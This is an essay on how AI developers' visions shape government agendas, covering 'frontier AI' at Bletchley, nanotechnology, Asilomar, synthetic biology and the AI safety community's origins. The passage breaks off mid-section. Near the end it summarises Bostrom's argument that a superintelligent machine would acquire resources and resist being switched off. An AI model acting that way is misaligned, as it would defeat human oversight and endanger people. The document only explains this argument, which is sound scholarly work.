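# How AI developers' visions of advanced systems become governance agendas

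## How sociologists study visions of technology

Much of the vocabulary that governments use for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the institutions they have set up to deal with it, began with AI developers. Small communities of developers, researchers and funders have long described futures in which machines equal or surpass humans. Some present this as a catastrophe to prevent, others as an abundance to reach. Governments have written parts of these descriptions into declarations, budgets and laws, and have rejected other parts. A vision here means a description of a future involving a technology that someone puts forward to change what people do now. Sociologists who studied visions of nuclear power, genetics and other technologies developed concepts to describe how a future imagined by a few people can become a task for a state.

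The phrase "frontier AI" is a small example. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, some of them staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed rules for the most capable models. Later that month OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. On 1 November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union said in the Bletchley Declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

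The overlap is too close to be chance, but it does not show whether the companies' picture of the future changed what the governments did or gave them a word for what they had already decided to do.

A few terms recur in these texts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though researchers dispute the definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers release better ones. A risk-focused vision mainly describes a future to avoid, such as loss of control over AI, while an aspirational vision mainly describes a future to reach, such as abundance or national leadership.

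### Imaginaries and vanguards

The best-known concept in this field is the sociotechnical imaginary, which Jasanoff and Kim introduced in *Containing the Atom* (2009) to explain why the United States and South Korea governed nuclear power so differently, although both linked it to their visions of nationhood. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control and therefore needed "containment". South Korean governments pursued "atoms for development", an imported idea that they built into the country's own scientific, technological and political practice. President Park Chung Hee wrote a broader version of this idea into the 1972 constitution, which he issued to extend his tenure. It included a new article on promoting the national economy, and science and technology for its sake. South Korea capped nuclear liability at 3 billion won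 in 1975, then about $6.2 million, and at 50 billion won in 2001, while the American total stood at $10 billion. The two countries also responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

Jasanoff and Kim defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show in how a nation designs and completes its scientific or technological projects. Such an imaginary describes a future as attainable and prescribes it as one the state should bring about. It comes with acts of state power, as officials set development priorities, allocate funds and pay for infrastructure. In 2015, Jasanoff revised the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (recounted in Richter, 2026, *Negotiating the future of AI*). The revised definition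 no longer mentions the nation, and it bases these visions on shared ideas of a social life that science and technology make attainable and that supports both in turn.

Under the newer definition, an imaginary must be "collectively held." Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society says in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* that an individual's vision, however persuasive, doesn't qualify unless other people adopt it and start working to make it real. "Institutionally stabilized" means that the vision must outlast a speech, which the Korean article also required. "Publicly performed" means that people keep enacting the vision in public, at summits or in budget debates. The word "desirable" is awkward for AI, because it leaves unclear whether a feared future can be an imaginary.

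Once the definition no longer referred to the nation, scholars could apply the concept to technology companies, foundations, environmental organisations and whole professions. The Harvard programme allows all of these and includes IBM and Apple among its examples. But Richter objects that empirical studies use the concept in quite different ways, and that it remains unclear about how an imaginary forms and how people settle contests between rival ones. Both processes are central to explaining how a company's idea reaches a ministry.

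Stephen Hilgartner's 2015 chapter on synthetic biology, *Capturing the Imaginary*, defines sociotechnical vanguards as groups that formulate particular visions of the future and act intentionally to realise them, at a time when those visions "have yet to be accepted by wider collectives, such as the nation" (quoted in Wilbanks 2017, *Real Vegan Cheese and the Artistic Critique of Biotechnology*). A vanguard vision is the vision that such a group promotes. The definition does not require technical skill, so a philosopher, a funder or a campaigner can belong to a vanguard. Members also need not agree on much. Wilbanks spent more than two years with amateur biologists who worked in the spirit of one such vision, and stressed how varied their viewpoints and agendas were.

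Later authors have loosened the term. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett describes a vanguard vision as the authoritative projection of a technological future by "those closest to its development". This definition adds a requirement of closeness to development, which would exclude many people who shaped ideas about AGI without building anything. It also drops the requirement that wider society has not yet accepted the vision. The second change matters more, because whether society has accepted the vision is what researchers need to find out. By Hilgartner's definition, the two essays are vanguard visions until someone shows that a wider collective has adopted them, and Barkett concedes that a close reading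 of texts cannot establish how audiences received them.

### How a promise turns into a duty

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future change funding, research and policy in the present. It covers the stages between a vanguard's vision and a shared imaginary. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) observed that many ventures in science and technology depend on expectations for their momentum, above all before there is a market, when investors must keep paying for something whose practical value nobody has yet demonstrated. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) called expectations "fundamentally 'generative'" and said that they guide activities, provide structure and legitimation, attract interest and foster investment. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) quotes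 this passage.

On this view, a forecast is partly an act. A company that announces a powerful system within five years may attract the engineers and capital that make the system more likely. The forecast can have this effect whether or not it proves correct, so its accuracy is a poor guide to its influence. Bareis and Katzenbach apply the communication scholar Vincent Mosco's line that myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead" to the recurring claim that "general AI" is about to arrive.

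Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, gave the most exact account of this process, the promise-requirement cycle. He and Arie Rip summarized it in 1998, writing that "what starts as an option can be labelled a technical promise" and may later become a requirement for technologists to meet and others to support.

1. **Promise.** Someone states that a technology could do something valuable. At this point it is one option among many, and ignoring it costs nothing.
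2. **Acceptance.** Other people begin to act as if the promise were credible. They need not believe it. A rival laboratory or a foreign ministry may doubt the claim and still hedge against the chance that competitors are right.
3. **Agenda.** The promise becomes a list of things to do, with milestones, a research programme and perhaps a budget line. Van Lente found this at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it.
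4. **Obligation.** The people on the agenda now have to deliver, and those outside it have to help or explain why they will not. The original promisers are bound as well, because their reputation hangs on the result.
5. **New promise.** Success invites a larger claim. Delay or failure calls for a revised one, since somebody has to justify the money already spent.

The most important step is from accepting a vision to setting an agenda. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how such promises create a horizon of expectation in which a new technology appears necessary. Once officials see it that way, they debate how fast to pursue the technology and under whose direction, rather than whether to pursue it. A warning can set off the same sequence. If a government accepts that a danger is coming, someone becomes responsible for measuring it and guarding against it.

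The cycle is limited as an explanation because researchers tend to find it by starting from a technology that attracted support and working backwards. Promises that nobody took up leave few records. A promise followed by a programme fits the pattern even if something else caused the programme.

### Who is certain, and when governments act

Acceptance depends on how sure people are, and those who know a technology best can be less certain about it than those who know it less well. Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The people who produced the accuracy figures knew the assumptions behind them and treated the figures with some caution. The strongest doubts came from people far from the programme, who were alienated from it or committed to a rival weapon. The most certain people were in between. They were programme managers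 and users of the technology, who were loyal to the institution but had no hand in producing the figures. MacKenzie drew uncertainty as a curve that dips in the middle and called it the certainty trough. The curve is a sketch from one field and does not measure anything about AI.

MacKenzie's scheme is still useful as a hypothesis. Ministers, their advisers and many investors stand at middle distance from AI research, where they hear a laboratory's conclusions but don't see its failed experiments. If the pattern holds, people would state a claim more confidently as it passed from the laboratory to the ministry, and an official text might be firmer than the research behind it. The scheme also shows that the phrase "those closest to its development" is ambiguous. The head of an AI company is close to the work in one sense, but is also a programme manager with capital to raise, and may be much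 more certain than an engineer in the same building.

Governments do not act on a conviction as soon as they form it. The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American federal policy on health and transport, describes three streams that develop largely independently: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists work out and keep ready, and politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and shifts in public mood. A policy window is the short period in which the streams meet. During it, people whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs present their proposal as a solution to a current problem, though the proposal often predates the problem.

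For a vanguard, this means that preparation in quiet years can decide the outcome. When officials need an answer within weeks, they will listen to a group that already has a definition, a numerical threshold and a sketch of a new agency. Kingdon's account can also make the vision less important, because it allows an election or a scandal to determine the timing entirely while the vision supplies only the content. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, describes imaginaries as less explicit, less tied to one issue, less goal-directed and less politically accountable than Kingdon's policy agendas. Voters can blame the sponsor of an agenda item, but an imaginary is closer to the set of assumptions that made the item look sensible.

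### States have visions of their own

Bareis and Katzenbach give the main reason to doubt that visions pass only from promoters to officials, as described so far. They compared fourteen official documents on AI that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany issued between July 2017 and June 2021. The documents included China's *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the summary of a White House summit with industry, President Emmanuel Macron's speech at the Collège de France and the German national strategy. Bareis and Katzenbach read the texts closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes and then worked out how these fit together into a story.

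The story was nearly the same everywhere. It first presents AI as inevitable, either as a break with all previous history or as the latest in a line of industrial revolutions, and AI seems to arrive by itself. Macron told his audience that the revolution was happening today, not in 50 or 60 years. Competition then makes adopting AI necessary. The Chinese plan calls it "a new focus of international competition", the US Department of Defense warned that failure to adopt it would weaken alliances and prosperity, and the German government wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Finally, the story presents the future as uncertain, with hopes and dangers that call for leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this last step contradicts the first. If the technology transforms society by itself, political leaders can do little to direct it. The contradiction is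 politically convenient because it lets a government demand commitment to AI in general and claim credit for the particular direction it takes.

The four countries differed on the direction AI should take. In its texts, Germany tied AI to manufacturing and to each citizen's self-determination. France promised a humanist AI for medicine and zero-emission transport, and Macron warned of technology as a "form of control authority". The Trump administration spoke of the American worker and the free market, and offered to remove barriers to innovation. Under the Chinese plan, AI would forecast threats to public security, detect changes in group psychology and help to maintain social stability. Bareis and Katzenbach therefore distinguish the countries' narratives, which were similar, from their imaginaries, which reflected each country's politics and economy.

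Their evidence is limited to what governments wrote. They also claim that funding and rules commit a country to its chosen path and may lock it in, but they argue this from theory and did not measure what the money did. They note that strategies can be radically revised, as happened after the American election of 2016. The comparison is still an important check on any account of developers' influence, because the language of revolution, race and inevitability was standard in official documents years before any declaration used the phrase "frontier AI". A government that used such language in 2023 or later may have been repeating its own earlier documents.

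Governments can also influence how companies describe AI. A ministry that funds AI in the name of national leadership gives companies a reason to present their products as serving that goal. *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, describes a general pattern in which shared visions of the future shape scientific and technological developments, which in turn influence how a society imagines its future. Bareis and Katzenbach describe governments as both subject to public and private narratives and powerful makers of expectations themselves.

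### A test of influence

To claim that a vision influenced a state, a researcher has to show how far the state adopted it and what caused it to do so. Uptake is a state's adoption of part of a vision, and it has four levels.

| Level of uptake | What the state does | "Frontier AI" by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Uses the vision's terms or definitions in an official text | Clear: the Bletchley Declaration |
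| Agenda | Treats the issue as one it must decide on | Partial: Britain had already called a summit on AI safety, and the frontier became its main subject |
| Institution or budget | Founds a body or commits money | Slight: Britain gave an existing taskforce a new name |
| Binding rule | Imposes a legal duty | None |

Not every vision starts at the lowest level and moves up through the others in order. For example, a parliament can pass a rule that a vanguard wanted without using any of the vanguard's language, and a government can repeat that language for years without spending any money on the vision.

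Three kinds of evidence help show whether a vision influenced a policy. The most tangible is text carried over from one document to another, and the more unusual the text, the stronger the evidence. A shared threshold or an odd definition points to a source, but a shared mention of "revolution" does not, because many governments were already using the word. The second kind is the movement of people. When someone who wrote a proposal takes a government post, the idea has a route into government, although the appointment doesn't show who won the arguments inside. The third is the order of events, which can rule out influence if the decision came before the vision but can't prove influence by itself.

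The hardest part is dealing with rival explanations. Four are common: companies lobby for profit, states compete with each other, a shocking event forces a response, or the government already had aims and picked the vision that suited them. Barkett discusses the commercial explanation, under which a sceptic from economics or management would read the essays of Altman and Amodei as signals, with the talk of inevitability supporting their companies' valuations and the humanitarian tone keeping regulators calm. Barkett accepts this reading but considers it incomplete, arguing that the essays also help to create the role of "authorized steward" of humanity's future, whose interests they then seem to express.

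That may well be true of why executives write, but it makes the commercial explanation almost impossible to separate from the visionary one. It is more practical to look for cases where the two predict different behaviour. Profit is a weak explanation when a company presses for a rule that would cost it money and help its competitors, but a strong one when the company acknowledges a danger in principle and opposes every rule that would apply to its current products. Refused proposals are also evidence, because a vanguard that wins only when the government wants the same thing has shown little influence of its own.

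The textual evidence is strong that the governments' definition of "frontier AI" drew on the companies' definition, and the small changes are as informative as the overlap. The companies' definition covered only models that exceed existing ones, and therefore only models not yet on the market. The governments wrote "match or exceed", which brought in the best systems already in use, and they added narrow AI systems with harmful capabilities. These changes show that someone on the government side edited the definition. Jade Leung, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, left OpenAI for the British government's AI safety body and became its chief technology officer. Her move establishes a channel between the company and the government, but not who drafted the governments' definition.

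The order of events narrows the claim. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for what it called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit. Both decisions came before the July paper and the founding of the Forum. The government did not put "frontier" in the taskforce's name until September. The phrase can therefore account for the name and perhaps the scope of the work, but not for the funding or the summit.

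Other explanations account for much of the rest. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 had made AI a public issue. Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and that aim required a summit whatever it was called. Limiting the subject to the most advanced models may also have made it easier to get American and Chinese officials to sign the same document. Commercial interest is a plausible explanation for the Forum's definition, which drew attention away from products already on sale, but a weaker one for the governments' broader definition. The developers demonstrably supplied a word and the outline of its definition in 2023, but the history of the phrase cannot show whether their earlier warnings had helped to bring about the April and June decisions.

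## Earlier cases: nanotechnology and synthetic biology

The phrase "frontier AI" is so recent that it is too early to tell which parts of the vision states will keep after the first summits and declarations. Two older visions have longer records. Nanotechnology's was of machines that build with single molecules, and synthetic biology's was of living cells assembled from standard parts. Both began with a few enthusiasts and led to national programmes, and both came with an attractive promise and a frightening warning.

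### Nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, while a research affiliate at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its central idea was the molecular assembler, a device that would position reactive molecules so precisely that it could build almost anything, including copies of itself. As Baum (2003) recounted in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler expected assemblers to manufacture without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to settlement. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction" he warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Assemblers that copied themselves without limit might consume the living world, a danger he introduced to readers as the "gray goo problem".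 He thought the technology inevitable and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to help society prepare for it.

The word "nanotechnology" spread faster than Drexler's idea. Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, had used it in 1974 for very precise machining, and Drexler gave it its popular meaning. Chemists and materials scientists then applied it to almost any work on the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. By 2003 Drexler was calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion with their work.

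In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress for nearly $500 million for fiscal 2001, close to double the previous year's spending. The White House promised "the next industrial revolution". Clinton's examples were materials far stronger than steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across, but he did not mention assemblers. Three months later Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* that brought the warning about self-replicating machines to a wide audience.

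Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon cages called fullerenes, was a leading advocate of the national programme. According to Baum, he believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. The Foresight Institute, a party to the quarrel, said that Smalley feared for government funding and so tried to dismiss Joy's concerns by arguing that assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he made two objections. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

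In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed on 1 December 2003, Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together, much as enzymes do, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal that way. Drexler then described a factory with conveyors and computer-controlled positioning devices, in which unwanted reactions rarely occur because the wrong molecules never meet. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction other than the intended one, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

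Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle their dispute. Drexler relied on the theoretical analysis in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and Smalley treated the lack of a working strategy as proof that none existed. Drexler said in a letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), that none of the scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

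The Senate passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 18 November and the House on 20 November. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December, two days after the exchange appeared. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four fiscal years from 2005. An earlier version of the bill would have ordered a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, including a timeline and a research agenda if the idea held up. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, something chemists could already do. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal sympathetic to Drexler on this point, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a nanotechnology trade association, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

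The journal's conclusion that the change had gutted the study was slightly too pessimistic, because the National Research Council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), did consider Drexler's proposals. It found that nobody could yet predict reliably how well such manufacturing would perform, and recommended experiments. Congress also addressed the warning in the law, ordering a second study, on responsible development, that was to cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. The promise of nanotechnology thus led to a programme with billions of dollars in funding, while the assembler and the warning led to one study each, and Drexler had no part in running any of this work.

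The New Atlantis claimed that without Drexler nobody would have heard of nanotechnology, and that politicians believed they were paying for his version of it. There is some evidence for this. On the day the House voted, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", and the White House website described manufacturing atom by atom. This distinctive language is much closer to Drexler's ideas than to products such as stain-resistant trousers. Even Smalley, the scientist who did most to discredit Drexler's main idea, wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event" for his own work in the field.

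But Smalley and his colleagues had discovered fullerenes in 1985, before the book came out, and materials scientists had their own reasons to want a federal programme. A wish to keep American industry ahead explains the budget at least as well as a belief in assemblers. Drexler's vision probably made the field exciting to politicians but had little effect on which research they funded. Once founded, the programme could continue without the vision. The agencies' spending authorisations expired after the 2008 fiscal year, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but many of the act's provisions have no expiry date, and Congress was still amending it in 2022.

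### The memory of Asilomar

Biologists had handled a warning about their own work more successfully a generation earlier. In February 1975, about 150 scientists and physicians met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genetic material from different organisms. The year before, some of them had called for a pause in certain experiments. In *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the Genetic Literacy Project republished the recollections of one of the four non-scientists there, whose job was to make the others understand how severe the penalties would be if a dangerous organism escaped.

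The meeting agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments judged more hazardous. It left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The warning had become a binding condition of funding in about sixteen months. The scientists who issued it had also defined the risk as a laboratory accident and proposed a remedy that let them continue their work.

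Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting still matters because of the model of scientific self-regulation it left behind, rather than any particular rule. Scientists say they took responsibility, earned the public's trust and secured the technology's benefits. Hurlbut accepts that the model can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but thinks it has bred distrust in the long run.

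At a summit marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts of it, Rice Magazine reported in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In the first, the meeting was a model of ethical self-government; in the second, it disrupted good science for no reason; and in the third, an elite used it to escape outside regulation. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, examined, among other things, how easy it had been for scientists to delay their research.

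### Synthetic biology

The engineers who set out to remake biology around the turn of the century promised a revolution in which anyone could take DNA parts from a shared collection and build cells that made fuels or drugs. Frow (2013), in *Making big promises come true?*, traces their approach to a 1999 research proposal by Adam Arkin and Drew Endy and to the BioBrick, which the MIT computer scientist Tom Knight designed in 2002. A BioBrick is a stretch of DNA with a known function and standardised ends, so that in principle a biologist can join any two of them. Knight and his colleagues compared it to the standard screw thread, which they credited with allowing "the industrial revolution to take off".

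Hilgartner, who developed the idea of the vanguard from this field, describes vanguard visions in the slides of a talk, *Whose Priority?*, as promises to realise *established* sociotechnical imaginaries through a specific technology. Research institutions create a demand for exciting new visions, and people come forward to supply them. The Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA, is an example. A scientific elite proposed it in the mid-1980s against much opposition from biologists, and the NIH was not interested at first. Its promoters won over Congress by citing health, commercial potential and competition with other countries. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reformulated the plan in 1988, and the project began in 1990. If Hilgartner is right, a vanguard gets its money by offering the state a new way to achieve something the state already wants. That makes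 the state more likely to adopt the vision, and it also makes the vanguard's own influence harder to see.

BioBricks worked less well in the laboratory than funding proposals had promised. Frow interviewed a small number of synthetic biologists in 2009 and attended more than a dozen meetings, some of which she helped to organise. Molecular biologists told her they could see at a glance that the original standard was flawed because it prevented a common way of fusing proteins. By 2013 researchers had formally proposed at least six variants. Joining two parts took about a week. Most of the researchers she spoke to had not put their own parts into a public collection, and few used other people's, which were unreliable and came with too little data.

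Governments still funded synthetic biology. In 2006, the US National Science Foundation granted $16 million to found Synberc, a research centre led from Berkeley. In 2011, a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to eliminate "the randomness of natural evolutionary advancement". Bensaude Vincent (2013) compared this goal to science fiction in *Between the possible and the actual*.

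The link between published visions and public funding is easiest to trace in Britain. In 2009 the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report saying that synthetic biology was "destined" to become critical to the nation's wealth. Richard Kitney, an engineer at Imperial College London who was himself promoting a new industrial revolution in biotechnology, chaired the inquiry. A group of scientists, companies and officials wrote a national roadmap in 2012. That November the Chancellor, George Osborne, told the Royal Society that "they say that synthetic biology will heal us, heat [us] and feed us", and his government named the field one of "eight great technologies". In July 2013 the science minister, David Willetts, announced more than £60 million for it. Marris and her colleague Jane Calvert, two social scientists in the roadmap group, concluded that its members had successfully used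 the document to obtain the public funds. Six publicly funded research centres followed within about two years.

The evidence that a vanguard influenced policy is stronger for synthetic biology than for nanotechnology. A member of the vanguard wrote the advice, its language reappeared in a minister's speech, and the budget came afterwards. The rival explanation is that a government looking for growth after the financial crisis would have backed some promising technology anyway, and synthetic biology was one of eight on its list. The vanguard can plausibly be credited with getting synthetic biology onto that list, but not with the government's decision to back promising technologies.

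### Fear of the public's fear

British officials took up a warning about synthetic biology, but it was more about the public than the organisms. In 2009 a British research council listed "public perceptions and fears" as the main threat to the field. Marris spent five years in and around the field's committees, and *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (Marris, 2015) reports that she found the same worry everywhere, that people would become afraid of the research and stop it, as they had with genetically modified (GM) crops. She called this "synbiophobia-phobia". The sociologist Arie Rip had earlier found a "nanophobia-phobia" among nanotechnologists, who attributed fears to the public even though the limited data available suggested that people appreciated their work.

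The evidence gives this worry little support. In a 2013 American survey, 61 per cent of respondents wanted the research to continue alongside more study of its effects, and 34 per cent wanted a ban until scientists understood the risks better. In 2010, British research councils paid for discussions with 129 members of the public, who met for 14 hours in total. They asked what the research was for, what scientists would gain from it and how scientists knew they were right. Officials took this as conditional support and a request for better risk regulation. In Marris's reading, the participants were asking who sets the research agenda, a question nobody had invited them to discuss.

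The same thing happened to Marris's own text. She and Calvert persuaded the roadmap group to rename a chapter on "Acceptability" as "Responsible Research and Innovation". But the final layout had a prominent "Public acceptability" subheading on their page, and the short list of recommendations kept only the word "responsibly", in a call to "accelerate technology responsibly to market". Marris was a participant with a stake in the outcome, but the change is visible in the published document. She also points out that scientific institutions complained that politicians took campaigners' warnings at face value, yet did the same with the field's promises.

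The past events that officials had in mind also mattered. *From experiments of concern to groups of concern* finds that Americans discussed the governance of synthetic biology with reference to Asilomar and self-governance, while the British referred to the dispute over GM crops.

One warning about the organisms themselves did spread widely. People routinely describe synthetic biology as increasing the danger that someone will turn peaceful research into a weapon. *Synthetic biology and biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) notes this and disputes much of the argument. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), by the same three researchers, identifies three bodies of relevant knowledge that policy discussions of the threat leave out. Both the threat and the promise of the field assume that engineers will soon make biology easy, so an official who has accepted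 one has little reason to doubt the other. Frow's week-long struggles to join two BioBricks cast doubt on that assumption.

### What to expect of AI

The two fields suggest that governments adopt promises more readily than warnings. The promises of nanotechnology and synthetic biology led to programmes and budgets, while the warning about self-replicating machines led only to a study. The warnings that did better were compatible with the promises. The warning at Asilomar came with a remedy that let research continue, and the fear of biological weapons rested on the assumption that the promised capabilities would arrive. Smalley, by contrast, thought Drexler's warning endangered the funding of a whole field, although Drexler thought the dangers made vigorous research imperative.

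Originators may also lose control of their vision, though the two cases differ. Drexler lost control of the word "nanotechnology" and of the research programme, and he lost the public debate over the science. The synthetic biologists' technical standard split into different versions, but they kept their seats on the committees that advised the government. They had laboratories and university posts in the field receiving the money, whereas Drexler was an outsider with his own institute.

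Both fields are known because they attracted money, which biases the comparison towards promises. Two cases are also enough to suggest an expectation but not to establish a rule. AI would be evidence against that expectation if a government founded an institution or passed a binding rule mainly because of a warning, despite objections from the companies that stood to gain from the promise. It would also be evidence against it if the people who first gave the warning still decided what it meant after the state had taken it up.

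## The community that formed around advanced AI

Like Drexler, the community around advanced AI began without laboratories. In the 1990s it had only mailing lists, and later a few small institutes that most computer scientists ignored. Today people from this community run AI companies, fund much of the research on AI's dangers, and advise governments on both the technology and its dangers.

### Builders and warners

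In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines grew more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Nobody organised around this fear until the 1990s, when it found an audience among the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom joined them that decade. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he opened the institute at Oxford in 2005 with a seed grant that paid a few people for three years, and one of his earliest hires was a fellow Extropian, Anders Sandberg.

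Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote on the Extropians' list, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. He originally wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. Within a few years he decided that it would probably kill everyone unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals.

The term "artificial general intelligence" came from the same community. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology, presented at a conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute, but hardly anyone noticed. Around 2002 the computer scientist Shane Legg suggested the term to his former employer Ben Goertzel as the title for a collection of essays, which came out in 2007. The term gave people who wanted to build a general mind a name for their goal, at a time when most AI researchers worked on narrow problems and avoided talking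 about general intelligence.

From 2006, Yudkowsky's institute held the annual Singularity Summits, where both enthusiasts and pessimists spoke. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit and used it to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who backed the event. Thiel became one of the first investors in DeepMind, which Legg and Hassabis founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011, Legg said that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

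Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to a much larger public. Its argument runs in four steps:

1. A machine that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, including the design of machines, could gain a decisive advantage over them.
2. Intelligence and goals are independent of each other, so a very capable machine need not care about anything people value.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. Bostrom's example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which would use up everything people need to live.
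4. People may get only one chance, so they have to solve the problem of control before anyone builds such a machine.

People who accept this argument may want to stop superintelligence from being built, or they may decide that if someone will build it anyway, careful people should get there first. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. That December he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, promising to benefit humanity as a whole. Several of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 as an "AI safety and research company". Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces that decision to the same "doomer" writings that now motivate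 people who want to stop the company.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the movement for ten years and is now one of its harshest critics, goes further. In a discussion in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that the profit motive explains at most half of the AI companies' behaviour, and that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". The claim about motives is plausible for the founders, given what Altman and Legg have said. The claim about AGI is much harder to defend, because the researchers who named the field of AI in 1956 already hoped to reproduce every feature of intelligence, and the success of large neural networks after 2012 would have drawn investors in any case. Torres also acknowledged that Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested for profit and that many employees do not share the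 founders' ideas.

### How the community produces knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, began researching this community at Princeton University in 2022 with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had just set up a foundation, the Future Fund, and Ahmed wanted to see how sudden funding would affect an already close-knit and well-placed group. She asked her colleagues what the work would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

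The resulting paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography. The researchers started from the Future Fund's grants and examined the places where the community forms and spreads its ideas. Those places brought together effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of existential risk. Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that the people interested in these ideas had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They found four practices that sustain it. Their paper is about the community, not ministries, but it is fairly easy to see how an official could use what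 each practice produces.

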